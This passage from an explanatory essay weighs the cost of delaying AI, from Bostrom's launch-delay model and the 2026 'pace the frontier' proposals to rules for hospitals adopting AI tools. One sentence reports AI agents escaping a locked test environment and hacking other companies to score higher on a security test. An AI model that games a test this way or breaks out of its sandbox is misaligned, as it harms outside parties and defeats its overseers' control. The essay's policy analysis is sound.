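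Waiting another year is worthwhile if it cuts the risk by more than the share of people who would die that year, multiplied by the chance that an immediate launch would have gone well. Very slow and very fast safety progress therefore both favour an early launch. In this example, if the risk fell by only 1% of its level each year, the best choice would be to launch today and accept the 50% chance of extinction. If it fell by 90% a year, the best delay would be about 20 months.

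Bostrom then makes later years count for less, which economists call discounting, and makes life after the launch better as well as longer. With the same starting risk and the same safety progress, his formulas give:

| What counts | Best delay | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|
| Years of life only | 8.8 years | 32% |
| Each later year counts 3% less | 15.3 years | 23% |
| Each later year counts 3% less, and life after the launch is twice as good | 5.7 years | 37% |

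Discounting future years lengthens the best delay, because most of the 1,400 years are far off, while an early death takes away the years people value most. A better life after the launch shortens the delay, because people lose more by waiting. Few people would accept a coin toss between doubling their remaining years and dying at once. Bostrom also allows for this aversion to risk, which makes the best delay somewhat longer.

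The best delay depends heavily on the model's simplifying assumption that everyone has a 2.5% chance of dying each year. The current rate is under 0.8%, since 170,000 deaths a day is about 62 million a year among 8.2 billion people. With that lower rate, the best delay in the first row becomes 28 years. That is too long, because the death rate among people alive today will rise as they age, so the right answer lies between 8.8 and 28 years.

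### Fast progress, then a short pause

Safety research will probably progress unevenly. Until somebody builds AGI, meaning AI about as capable as people at nearly everything, researchers can study only weaker systems. Once AGI exists, they can test it directly and use it to help with the research. Bostrom expects a burst of very fast progress lasting weeks or months, then about a year of fairly fast progress, and then a slowdown as researchers run out of easier problems.

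If he is right, waiting a month just after AGI arrives improves safety much more than waiting a month now. In most of his scenarios, the best pause at that point lasts between a few months and a few years. In some, speeding up beforehand is worthwhile because it brings this productive period sooner.

Bostrom also models a developer that keeps testing the AI during the pause. A good policy then bases the launch date on the results, so the developer launches early if the AI keeps passing and waits longer if it keeps failing. This testing is useful only if the people in charge would delay the launch after a failed test.

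He worries that a badly designed pause could be worse than none. If governments stop AI development too early, the public may refuse to accept another pause when it matters. The work could move to less careful countries or to the military. If chips and algorithms kept improving during a ban, AI could leap forward when it ended. A temporary ban could also become permanent. He is least worried about a leading company using part of its lead to take extra precautions, because that kind of pause ends when a rival catches up.

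### People who are not yet born

Extinction would also prevent future generations from being born. If only people alive today count, a year's delay is worthwhile when it cuts the risk of extinction by roughly 0.8 percentage points, because that is the share of people who die each year. If ten future generations of the same size count equally, a cut of about 0.07 points is enough. Bostrom himself argued in 2003 that even very long delays could be worthwhile if they made extinction less likely.

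In *Full speed ahead!*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström objects strongly to leaving these people out. He thinks the restriction lets Bostrom publish a case for rushing and then disown it as merely what one moral view implies. He also doubts that the model describes what living people want. He expects the average person would refuse even a 1% risk of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 in exchange for the prospect of living to 1,000. That is a guess, but a survey could test it.

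Bostrom has told critics that he wouldn't defend the present-people view as correct all things considered, but thinks it worth working out because it may be one part of a sounder view. He adds that voters and governments usually give little weight to people who might live in future millennia, and care relatively little even about living people in other countries. He also writes in the paper that its analysis doesn't by itself support any policy. This is a reasonable defence of a philosophical exercise, but "swift to harbor" is advice about what to do, and Häggström fears that policymakers will take it literally.

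Another objection is that Bostrom's simple model, as he notes, does not distinguish a risk that everyone dies from the certain death of the same share of people. A 97% chance that everyone dies therefore counts the same as the certain death of 97% of people so that the rest can live 1,400 years. Hardly anyone would accept the second deal, and the first is worse for anyone who cares about the future, because it would probably leave no survivors. Bostrom answers that killing people by lottery may differ morally from letting technology advance, even if the results are the same. This answer relies on the distinction between doing and allowing harm, which his model leaves out.

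### Consent

Häggström objects that Bostrom says nothing about consent. A heart patient agrees to her operation, but a company that launched superintelligence would in effect be operating on everybody. Häggström admits that requiring everyone's agreement would amount to a ban, so he asks for the agreement of a solid majority of the world's population. An October 2025 open letter with over 50,000 signatures made a similar demand, the Center for AI Safety reported. It called for a ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it will be safe and the public strongly supports it.

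Anyone who objects on grounds of consent has to treat consent as a condition for launching, because giving extra weight to harm barely changes the result. If harm to people who can't refuse counts double, the highest acceptable risk in Bostrom's simple model drops only from 97% to 94%, since the 1,400 years outweigh nearly everything else.

People who would die during a delay haven't agreed to it either. Bostrom points out that the old, the sick and the poor have the most to gain from an early launch and the least to lose, so giving priority to the worst off favours launching sooner. In a worldwide vote, young and healthy people could outvote the dying.

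### If AI does not bring very long lives

The high acceptable risks depend on the 1,400 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, Bostrom's figure for the highest acceptable risk would be 33%. If only 15% of people gained those 20 years, it would be about 7%.

The model also assumes that death rates fall on the day of the launch. Bostrom says AI just short of AGI would be slow to reduce deaths, because new medicines have to pass trials and then spread around the world. Cures from a superintelligence would face the same obstacles unless it found a way around them.

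Progress in ordinary medicine would also weaken the case for hurry. If people became confident that age-related decline would slow by 90% within five years even without superintelligence, Bostrom thinks it might make sense to wait 50 years. Most people now alive could then expect to survive the wait, and fewer people would die during it than during a ten-year delay today.

### The 2026 proposals to slow down

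On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked into at least two other companies to try to score higher on a security test, as Axios reported. A week later, employees of the leading AI companies published a short letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. Willison (2026) counted 1,324 signatures and quoted the signatories' request that the US government support international work on tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They want companies and countries to have the means to slow down together, because each is under pressure not to slow down alone. The Decoder noted that the letter doesn't call for anyone to stop.

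Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, signed it and has since proposed specific limits. His father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, so he knows what delay can mean for patients. But in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) says that AI has begun to speed up its own development and that safety work can't keep up. He thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous AI. Today's models are strong enough, and he believes an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. Bostrom also thinks a late pause is better than an early one, though he would have developers hurry until AGI exists.

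In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still rejects a general pause, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first, but he wants a law that sets a speed limit on AI that builds AI. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports a proposed wait of 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model may help build the next one. Anthropic will start with a 14-day wait, which it may lengthen, according to the Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, reports that the company has also delayed training its next model by six weeks and is moving over 100 staff to safety work.

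Bostrom's way of counting can be used to estimate roughly how much such a wait would have to reduce the risk of extinction to be worthwhile. About 15 million people, or 0.2% of the world's population, die in 90 days. Even if a 90-day wait postponed the end of ageing by the full 90 days, cutting the chance of extinction by about 0.2 percentage points would make it worthwhile. A 14-day wait would need to cut it by only about 0.03 points. The required cuts would add up over several generations of models, but the total would still be small compared with the risks that worry Amodei.

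A fixed waiting period has an end date, unlike a demand for proof that an AI is safe. But waiting doesn't lower the risk by itself, because a company could let 90 days pass and learn nothing. Amodei therefore also wants outside evaluators working inside the companies.

Critics attack the plan from both sides. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) wrote in September that Anthropic was winning the AI race and preparing to go public, and questioned whether the industry should police itself. A legal wait would bind Anthropic's rivals too, which could protect its lead. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) wants more caution, calls Anthropic's safety standards "woefully inadequate", and objects that Amodei gives no argument for his claim that careful work can make the risks very small.

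### Whether patients would pay for a slowdown

Mika Newton (2026) argues in *Why a slowdown on AI could cost patients their lives* that the people calling for caution have forgotten the sick. Newton runs a company that assembles patients' medical records, so a slowdown in medical AI could hurt the business. Newton writes that diagnostic errors kill or permanently disable 795,000 Americans a year, and cites the Johns Hopkins sepsis alert and the Swedish breast screening trial as proof that AI can help.

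The 795,000 figure is the total harm from diagnostic error, and AI would prevent only some of it. The sepsis study found only an association, so it can't show how many lives the software saved. The Swedish trial is much better evidence, but its software was in use by 2021 and doesn't need the next frontier model. Newton partly concedes this, and asks people who want to slow only frontier models to say so and write an exception for medicine. Amodei's speed limit already applies only to frontier models, so hospitals could keep buying and using stroke detectors.

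Whether patients lose anything depends on what a company delays:

- If it waits before using a finished model to build the next one, it can still sell the finished model to hospitals, so the only tools it delays are those that need the next model.
- If it postpones training, it also delays the tools that need the next model, and everything built on existing models carries on.
- If it finishes a model and doesn't release it, every tool that needs that model has to wait.

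Anthropic has now also paused the general release of new frontier models until its safety and security work catches up, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026). The loss from delay is largest where older models can't do the job, as in some security work or drug research. Giving vetted users early access, as Anthropic did with Mythos, can reduce this loss and gives protective uses a head start. The loss is much smaller where people already have a good enough model and aren't using it, as with most of the medical tools described so far.

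If the invented warning tool from the discussion of the cost of delay prevents 2 deaths per 1,000 patients and reaches 15% of a million patients a year, a 90-day delay leads to about 75 deaths. If a thousand such tools all needed the same unreleased model, the total would be 75,000, which is terrible but still about 200 times smaller than the 15 million in Bostrom's calculation. Bostrom's figure is so much larger because he counts nearly all deaths, which a slowdown could cause only by postponing the end of ageing, whereas Newton counts the deaths that particular tools could prevent.

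People who ask for a delay need to show that it would make AI noticeably safer. Comparing 75,000 deaths with 8 billion isn't enough, because by that comparison a cut in extinction risk of one in 100,000 would justify the delay. Nobody can measure a change that small, and anyone could claim it for any delay, year after year.

### What would change people's minds

Anthropic's 14-day waits could provide some of the missing evidence if the company and its evaluators published what they found during each one. If some of those findings led Anthropic to change a model or hold it back, people who want speed would have a good reason to accept longer waits. If a dozen waits changed nothing, that would weaken the case for waiting, though it might only mean that the tests were poor. More incidents like OpenAI's would strengthen the case, especially if a company had tested the AI beforehand and missed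 the problem.

The case for a slowdown would be weaker if rivals or secret programmes caught up during the delays, because the world would then get the same AI a little later from a less careful developer. It would also be weaker if a new frontier model produced treatments that older models couldn't, and patients got them quickly. For people who share Bostrom's view, early success with drugs that slow ageing would strengthen the case for a slowdown, because more people alive today would live through a delay.

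## How an institution can weigh both errors before it decides

Few AI tools could permanently take away everyone's ability to change course. With most of them, an institution can act on a guess, watch what happens and change its mind, so it mainly needs to know how good the guess has to be.

### The break-even rule

Suppose a tool has a chance $p$ of working. If it works, it prevents $B$ deaths a year, and if it doesn't, it causes $H$ deaths a year. On average, adopting it prevents $pB - (1-p)H$ deaths a year, which is better than nothing when

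$$p > \frac{H}{B+H}$$

The physicians Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer worked out this rule for doctors who must decide whether to treat a patient before they are sure of the diagnosis, as *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) explains. If a tool saves 20 lives a year when it works and loses 5 when it doesn't, the break-even chance of it working is 5/25, or 20%. An institution that gives the tool a 30% chance of working should therefore adopt it, even though it expects the tool to fail. That decision is hard to defend in public, especially where staff are blamed for errors they make with AI.

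Djulbegovic and colleagues also let people weigh harm from a treatment more heavily than harm from the disease. Counting harm from the tool double, which is reasonable when the people at risk can't refuse it, raises the break-even chance in this example from 20% to 33%.

Tools that do more good for sicker patients need a slightly different rule. An institution can divide the risk of harm from the tool by the share of bad outcomes it prevents, and use the tool where patients' risk without it is higher than the result. If an alert prevents a fifth of deaths but causes one death per 1,000 patients through needless treatment, it is worth using only on wards where more than 5 in 1,000 patients would die without it.

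Doctors rarely use these rules, partly because the answers often look implausible next to what doctors actually do.

### Four choices over five years

The break-even rule compares adopting a tool with never adopting it, but most institutions have more choices. Suppose a group of hospitals is considering a tool that has an even chance of working, and a year of use by anyone is enough to show whether it does. Each choice is judged by the number of lives it saves over five years.

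- If the group adopts the tool everywhere and can't withdraw it, it saves 7.5 lives a year on average (half of 20 minus half of 5), or 37.5 in all.
- If it waits a year for other people's evidence, it saves nobody that year. After that it uses the tool only if it works, which saves 10 lives a year on average, or 40 in all.
- If it runs a one-year trial in a fifth of its hospitals, it gets a fifth of 7.5 in the first year and then the same 40, or 41.5 in all.
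- If it adopts the tool everywhere, monitors it, and can withdraw it for free after a year, it gets 7.5 and then 40, or 47.5 in all.

Being able to withdraw the tool saves an expected 10 lives here, the difference between 47.5 and 37.5, which is called its option value. Being able to withdraw also makes it worth trying tools that will probably fail. A tool that works saves 100 lives over the five years, while a bad one causes 5 extra deaths before the hospitals drop it, so trying it saves more lives on average than never using it if the chance of success is above about 5%.

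The ranking changes if nobody else is testing the tool, because the group that waits a year then learns nothing about it. If that group adopts the tool everywhere for the remaining four years and cannot withdraw it, it saves only 30 lives. If it monitors the tool and can withdraw it, it saves 37.5, ten fewer than if it had adopted the tool this way from the start.

Withdrawing a tool may also cause harm, perhaps because staff have forgotten how to work without it. Suppose removing a failed tool from every hospital would cause 20 deaths, and removing it from a fifth of them would cause 4.

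| Lives saved over five years | Others test, withdrawal is free | Nobody else tests | Withdrawal costs 20 lives | Nobody else tests and withdrawal costs 20 lives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adopt everywhere, no way back | 37.5 | 37.5 | 37.5 | 37.5 |
| Wait a year | 40 | 30 | 40 | 30 |
| Trial in a fifth of hospitals | 41.5 | 41.5 | 39.5 | 39.5 |
| Adopt everywhere and monitor | 47.5 | 47.5 | 37.5 | 37.5 |

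Adopting everywhere with monitoring remains the best choice as long as removing a failed tool would cause fewer than 15 deaths. Above that number, the group should wait if others are testing the tool and run a trial if they aren't.

The estimate of 47.5 lives saved also depends on the group noticing if the tool fails. Hospitals that give it to everyone have no comparison group, which is how kidney alerts came to look useful in so many studies. If the group detected a bad tool only 40% of the time, the estimate would drop to 41.5, no better than the trial. The group could avoid this by giving the tool to four fifths of its hospitals, chosen at random, and comparing them with the rest. That would save 46 lives, 4.5 more than a trial in one fifth of the hospitals, with an equally good comparison. Penda did something similar when it gave its AI assistant to half its clinicians.

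No test is perfect, so the group could still make either of two mistakes after the first year. Dropping a tool that works would lose 80 lives over the remaining four years, and keeping a bad one would lose 20. The group should therefore keep the tool unless the chance that it works, given the evidence, is below 20%.

### How strict a trial should be

Drug regulators usually require much stronger evidence than that. They normally limit a trial's false-positive rate, the chance that a useless product passes, to 2.5%, however deadly the disease.

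Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015), in *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?*, proposed setting a trial's accepted false-positive rate by the severity of the disease. On a scale where 1 is death, they put the harm of approving a useless drug at 0.07 per patient, based on American data on the side effects of medical treatment. They set the harm of rejecting a drug that works equal to the severity of the disease, which they calculated from deaths and disability. They also counted the harm done during the trial, when some patients may take a useless drug and everyone else waits longer for a good one. Then they looked for the trial design that did the least harm on average, assuming an even chance that the drug works.

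The drug passes if its result, measured in standard errors, is above

$$z = \frac{s}{2} - \frac{\ln R}{s}$$

Here $R$ is the harm of rejecting a good drug divided by the harm of approving a useless one, and $s$ is the average result for a drug that works. For pancreatic cancer, $R$ is about 10 and $s$ is about 2.8, so the bar for approval is about 0.6, compared with the usual 1.96.

| Disease | Severity | Best false-positive rate | Patients in each group |
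|---|---|---|---|
| Pancreatic cancer | 0.71 | 27.9% | 1,027 |
| Cirrhosis of the liver | 0.49 | 16.6% | 1,300 |
| Heart disease from high blood pressure | 0.27 | 8.1% | 1,633 |
| Diabetes | 0.05 | 1.3% | 2,387 |
| Prostate cancer | 0.05 | 1.2% | 2,414 |

"Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?" (Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat, 2019) weighs the harm of approving an ineffective drug against the harm of rejecting an effective one. It puts the best limit on the chance of approving an ineffective drug at 23.9% to 27.8% for pancreatic cancer and 1.2% to 1.5% for prostate cancer. By these estimates, the usual 2.5% limit is too strict for the deadliest diseases and slightly too lax for less deadly ones.

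The results depend heavily on the assumed chance that the drug works. Montazerhodjat and Lo report that raising it from 50% to 60% moves the best false-approval rate for pancreatic cancer from 27.9% to 51.2%, so a useless drug would be more likely to pass than to fail. Setting it to 10% in their formulas gives a rate of about 4%, close to the present standard. Ten percent is roughly the share of drugs entering human tests that used to win approval, though a drug that has reached its final trial has better odds. If regulators used the 27.9% rate when only one drug in ten worked, about 72% of the drugs they approved would be useless. The model leaves out the harm to patients who would take one of these instead of a drug that works.

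According to *Considering some anti-Bayesian arguments in the context of FDA draft guidance* (2026), the FDA's draft guidance on trials that start from such an estimate treats the estimate as information from before the study, not as a personal belief. Companies already use such information to decide how many patients to enrol.

The general idea applies to AI, even if the exact rates don't. A hospital should accept weaker evidence for a sepsis alert than for an app that treats mild insomnia. Montazerhodjat and Lo would have a board of patients estimate the harms, which makes sense because people with a fatal illness may see the risks very differently from a regulator.

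### Tools that keep improving

The hospitals discussed so far were choosing whether to use a tool that doesn't change. But next year's AI tool will probably be better than today's, and a buyer who installs today's may find it expensive to switch. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* models this problem for a firm, using invented numbers. Its author, Gaurav Tewari, works at an investment firm that specialises in AI and business software.

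A firm chooses today between installing an AI tool, running a pilot and waiting. A year later it sees how much AI has improved and, if it hasn't installed the tool, can decide again. The tool earns, each year, the firm's skill at using AI multiplied by the AI's quality. The firm's skill is 0.8, today's AI scores 1 and next year's should score about 1.8, though nobody knows exactly. Installing the tool costs 2.

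Installing the tool pays only if the firm's skill multiplied by the AI's score exceeds 2. If the firm waits until next year, its skill will be 0.8, so the AI would have to score above 2.5. That is unlikely, so waiting is worth 0.014. A pilot costs 0.12 and raises the firm's skill to 1.2, so installing pays if the AI scores above 1.67. The pilot is worth 0.117 after subtracting its cost, and it would still beat waiting if it cost nearly twice as much.

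The value of installing the tool now depends on how much of the AI's improvement the installed system can absorb without an expensive rebuild. If it can absorb a fifth, installing now loses 0.098, and the pilot is the best choice. If it can absorb four fifths, installing now is worth 0.358 and beats the pilot. Faster progress can strengthen the case for a pilot. If next year's AI is expected to score 2.4, a pilot is worth 0.726, while installing now is worth 0.016 if the system can absorb only a fifth of the improvement.

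Tewari's advice to pilot early and commit late therefore applies to systems that are hard to upgrade, and only when the pilot teaches the firm something that will still be useful with the next model. Learning which cases need human judgment or how to measure the quality of the results would qualify, but a polished demonstration probably wouldn't. Tewari also recommends deciding in advance which result would lead the firm to install the tool and which would make it stop, because otherwise a pilot can go on indefinitely.

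The advice fits hospitals less well. In the model, a pilot earns nothing and nobody dies while the firm waits, but a hospital's pilot can help patients immediately, and a delay can harm patients outside the pilot. Hospitals should therefore commit sooner than the model suggests. Lock-in is a problem for them too, though. Many hospitals kept using Epic's old sepsis model for years after its replacement came out.

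### Running a tool silently

In a silent trial, an institution runs the tool on real cases but hides the results from staff. The Hospital for Sick Children in Toronto did this with AI that reads ultrasound scans to predict which babies with swollen kidneys will need surgery. *The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) reports that the AI had an AUC of 0.90 on old scans. On new patients in late 2020, its AUC was 0.50, no better than guessing, and it flagged every kidney as needing surgery.

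The team first suspected the cause was the new patients, who were younger and more often had trouble with the right kidney. Adjusting for those differences barely helped. The main problem was that the hospital had saved the old images as JPEG files and the new ones as PNG files. Once the team converted the new images, the score rose to 0.85, and it reached 0.91 on a later group of patients after more training. If the hospital had used the AI immediately, doctors would have got a useless warning about every baby.

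Smaller drops in performance are common. In *DEPLOYR*, most of the 12 models that predict laboratory results scored several percentage points lower on current patients than on old records. A recent British project also ran an AI that looks for signs of lung cancer on chest X-rays without showing its radiologists the results, according to *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection*.

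A silent trial can't show whether staff will act on the tool's advice or whether patients will do better. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* covers 75 trials and finds that nearly all reported technical scores, but far fewer checked the AI's output against what was wrong with the patient. Nobody benefits from the tool while it runs silently. In the worked example, a silent year would save at most 40 lives, the same as waiting. Institutions should therefore keep silent trials short and use them to catch technical faults.

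### Staged release

With a staged release, a bad tool reaches only a few people before somebody notices the problem. CrowdStrike, a company whose software protects computers from hackers, staged its ordinary releases. Its own staff got a new version first, then early adopters, then everyone else, and customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. But updates about new threats skipped these stages.

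On 19 July 2024, one of those updates crashed Windows computers around the world. A bug in CrowdStrike's checking software had let the faulty file through, according to CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024). The company withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but that didn't help the machines that had already crashed. Axios' *CrowdStrike changes internal testing after global outage* (2024) reported Microsoft's estimate that 8.5 million machines crashed. If the update had gone to 1% of those machines first, it would have crashed about 85,000. The failures were immediate, so an hour's wait between stages would probably have been enough to stop the rollout. CrowdStrike has since promised to release these updates in stages too.

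The weakness of a staged rollout is that people skip stages when a tool seems urgent, as protective tools often do. A small first stage can also miss rare harms. If 3,000 patients use a tool and none die from it, the true risk of death could still be as high as about 1 in 1,000.

A first stage is also wasted if the institution doesn't act on what it learns. By 22 May 2026, Anthropic and its first Glasswing partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, and Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) already identified checking and repairing them as the bottleneck. Anthropic still widened access in June, and the backlog kept growing.

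### Conditional approval

A regulator or health service can let people use a tool for a limited time while its maker collects the missing evidence. Britain's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which advises the NHS on which treatments to use, launched a process for this in 2022 and has since used it for several AI products. NICE's *Artificial intelligence (AI) technologies to help detect fractures on X-rays* (2025) allows urgent care clinics to use certain AI products for two years to look for broken bones on X-rays. The makers must report on their progress every year, and NICE can withdraw its approval if they don't.

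NICE doesn't approve every product this way. In *Artificial intelligence (AI) technologies to aid opportunistic detection of vertebral fragility fractures* (2025), it allowed five products that look for spinal fractures to be used for three years and said three others needed more research before the NHS could fund them. In its *Evidence generation plan for artificial intelligence (AI) technologies to aid opportunistic detection*, it also warned hospitals to check that a product was likely to stay on the British market before studying it.

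Germany has more results to judge by. Since 2020, doctors there have been able to prescribe health apps, many of which the government lists provisionally. *Provisional Listing of Digital Healthcare Applications Digas Improves Patients' Access to Healthcare* reports 57 provisional listings among 69 apps up to February 2025. Of the 38 whose trial period had ended, the government permanently listed the 28 that proved their benefit and removed the other 10. By the break-even rule, a 74% success rate justifies provisional listing unless a failed app does nearly three times as much harm as a successful one does good, and few health apps are likely to be that harmful.

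Prescription health apps can be expensive. German insurers had spent 400 million euros on them by the end of 2025, according to osna.fm's *Why Only One in Five Digital Health Tools Prove Their Worth*. Makers set their own price for the first year, even if they haven't yet proved that their app helps patients. heise's *Insurers critique high costs and low benefits of prescription apps* reports the insurers' complaint that the six most expensive apps were all listed provisionally, and that two of them were later removed for lack of proof. The insurers pay for the apps, so they have an interest in lower prices, but the rule does reward makers who enter the market without evidence. Keeping the price low until a maker provides proof would give it a reason to gather evidence sooner.

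### An expiry date on every refusal

NICE's conditional approvals end on a fixed date, but refusals often don't. NICE plans to review its guidance on AI that reads chest X-rays only if new evidence is likely to change it. If guidance like that keeps a tool out of hospitals, new evidence will arrive more slowly, and the refusal could stay in place after the reasons for it no longer hold.

The closest real example of an expiry date is the old 180-day limit on how long the FDA could hold up a new drug. But reviewers may rush to meet a deadline, as they seem to have done after 1992, and officials could renew every refusal out of habit.

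Both problems would be smaller if an institution stated what evidence would change each refusal, and if it ran a trial when a refusal expired instead of approving the tool automatically. A year is probably long enough for a refusal of an AI tool to last, because by then the product is likely to run on a different model and the old test results may no longer apply.

### Publishing the cost of waiting

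An institution that decides to wait could also publish the harm it expects the wait to cause. In the worked example, it would say that waiting a year would lead to 20 more deaths if the tool works and prevent 5 if it doesn't, and that it considers both cases equally likely. Anyone who disagreed could then dispute a particular number.

Most estimates of this kind have come from outsiders or after the decision. RAND's model of driverless cars is a good example because readers can enter their own assumptions. But these estimates are easy to inflate, as some of the drug-lag figures were. Officials have little reason to publish a figure that critics could use against them, so someone senior would have to require them to.

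An institution can also misjudge what people do while they wait. Mulligan argues that studies of drug regulation are incomplete if they ignore the unapproved, possibly unsafe treatments that patients use in the meantime. Similarly, patients who can't get an approved medical chatbot may ask a general one, so the harm from waiting depends on how good the general chatbot's advice is.

### When the numbers can't be trusted

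All these calculations need an estimate of the chance that the tool works, and experts' guesses are probably biased against AI. Lehner and Yeo expect experts to overestimate how often the AI will lead them into a mistake and underestimate how often it will save them from one, because people overrate their own accuracy. Experts may also look back at a case the AI got wrong and mistakenly believe they would have got it right. Lehner and Yeo therefore advise against relying on expert judgment for these probabilities.

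Records of similar tools are a better starting point, such as the 28 of 38 German apps that proved their benefit. A rough range may also be enough. If the tool in the example can be withdrawn for free after a year, it is worth trying at any chance of success above 5%, so a committee that agrees only that the chance is between 10% and 60% can still act. But if a failure could kill 10,000 people a year, the chance of success must be above 99.8%, and nobody can estimate a probability that precisely.

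The calculations also assume that the harm stays with the people who use the tool and ends when they stop, but some harms spread. Sepsis alerts can lead to needless antibiotics, which breed resistant bacteria that may infect patients in hospitals that never bought the alert. A hospital that counts only its own patients will miss those infections.

A small trial also gives less protection against a harm that spreads. A harm that starts with one case and doubles every month reaches 4,096 cases after a year. At that rate of growth, starting with a fifth as many cases delays the harm by less than two and a half months. For harms like this, frequent checks and a way to stop the spread matter more than a small first stage, and switching off the tool may not be enough to stop it.

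Finally, the developer often supplies the numbers. NICE's *Consultation comments and responses* on its fracture guidance records one commenter's complaint that industry-sponsored studies showed better results than others, and their request for independent evaluation. An inflated estimate can change the decision. If the tool in the example saves 5 lives a year when it works, instead of the 20 its developer promised, the break-even chance is 50% instead of 20%. Under Isakov and colleagues' proposal, a company that persuaded the FDA that its pancreatic cancer drug had a 60% chance of working, instead of 50%, would nearly double its chance of getting a useless drug approved.

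Montazerhodjat and Lo would let outsiders advise on the numbers but leave the decision to the FDA, so that no one could manipulate the process. An institution can also ask someone who doesn't sell the tool to test it. If it can't find anyone, it can tie the developer's payment to the tool's results, so that the developer loses money by exaggerating.
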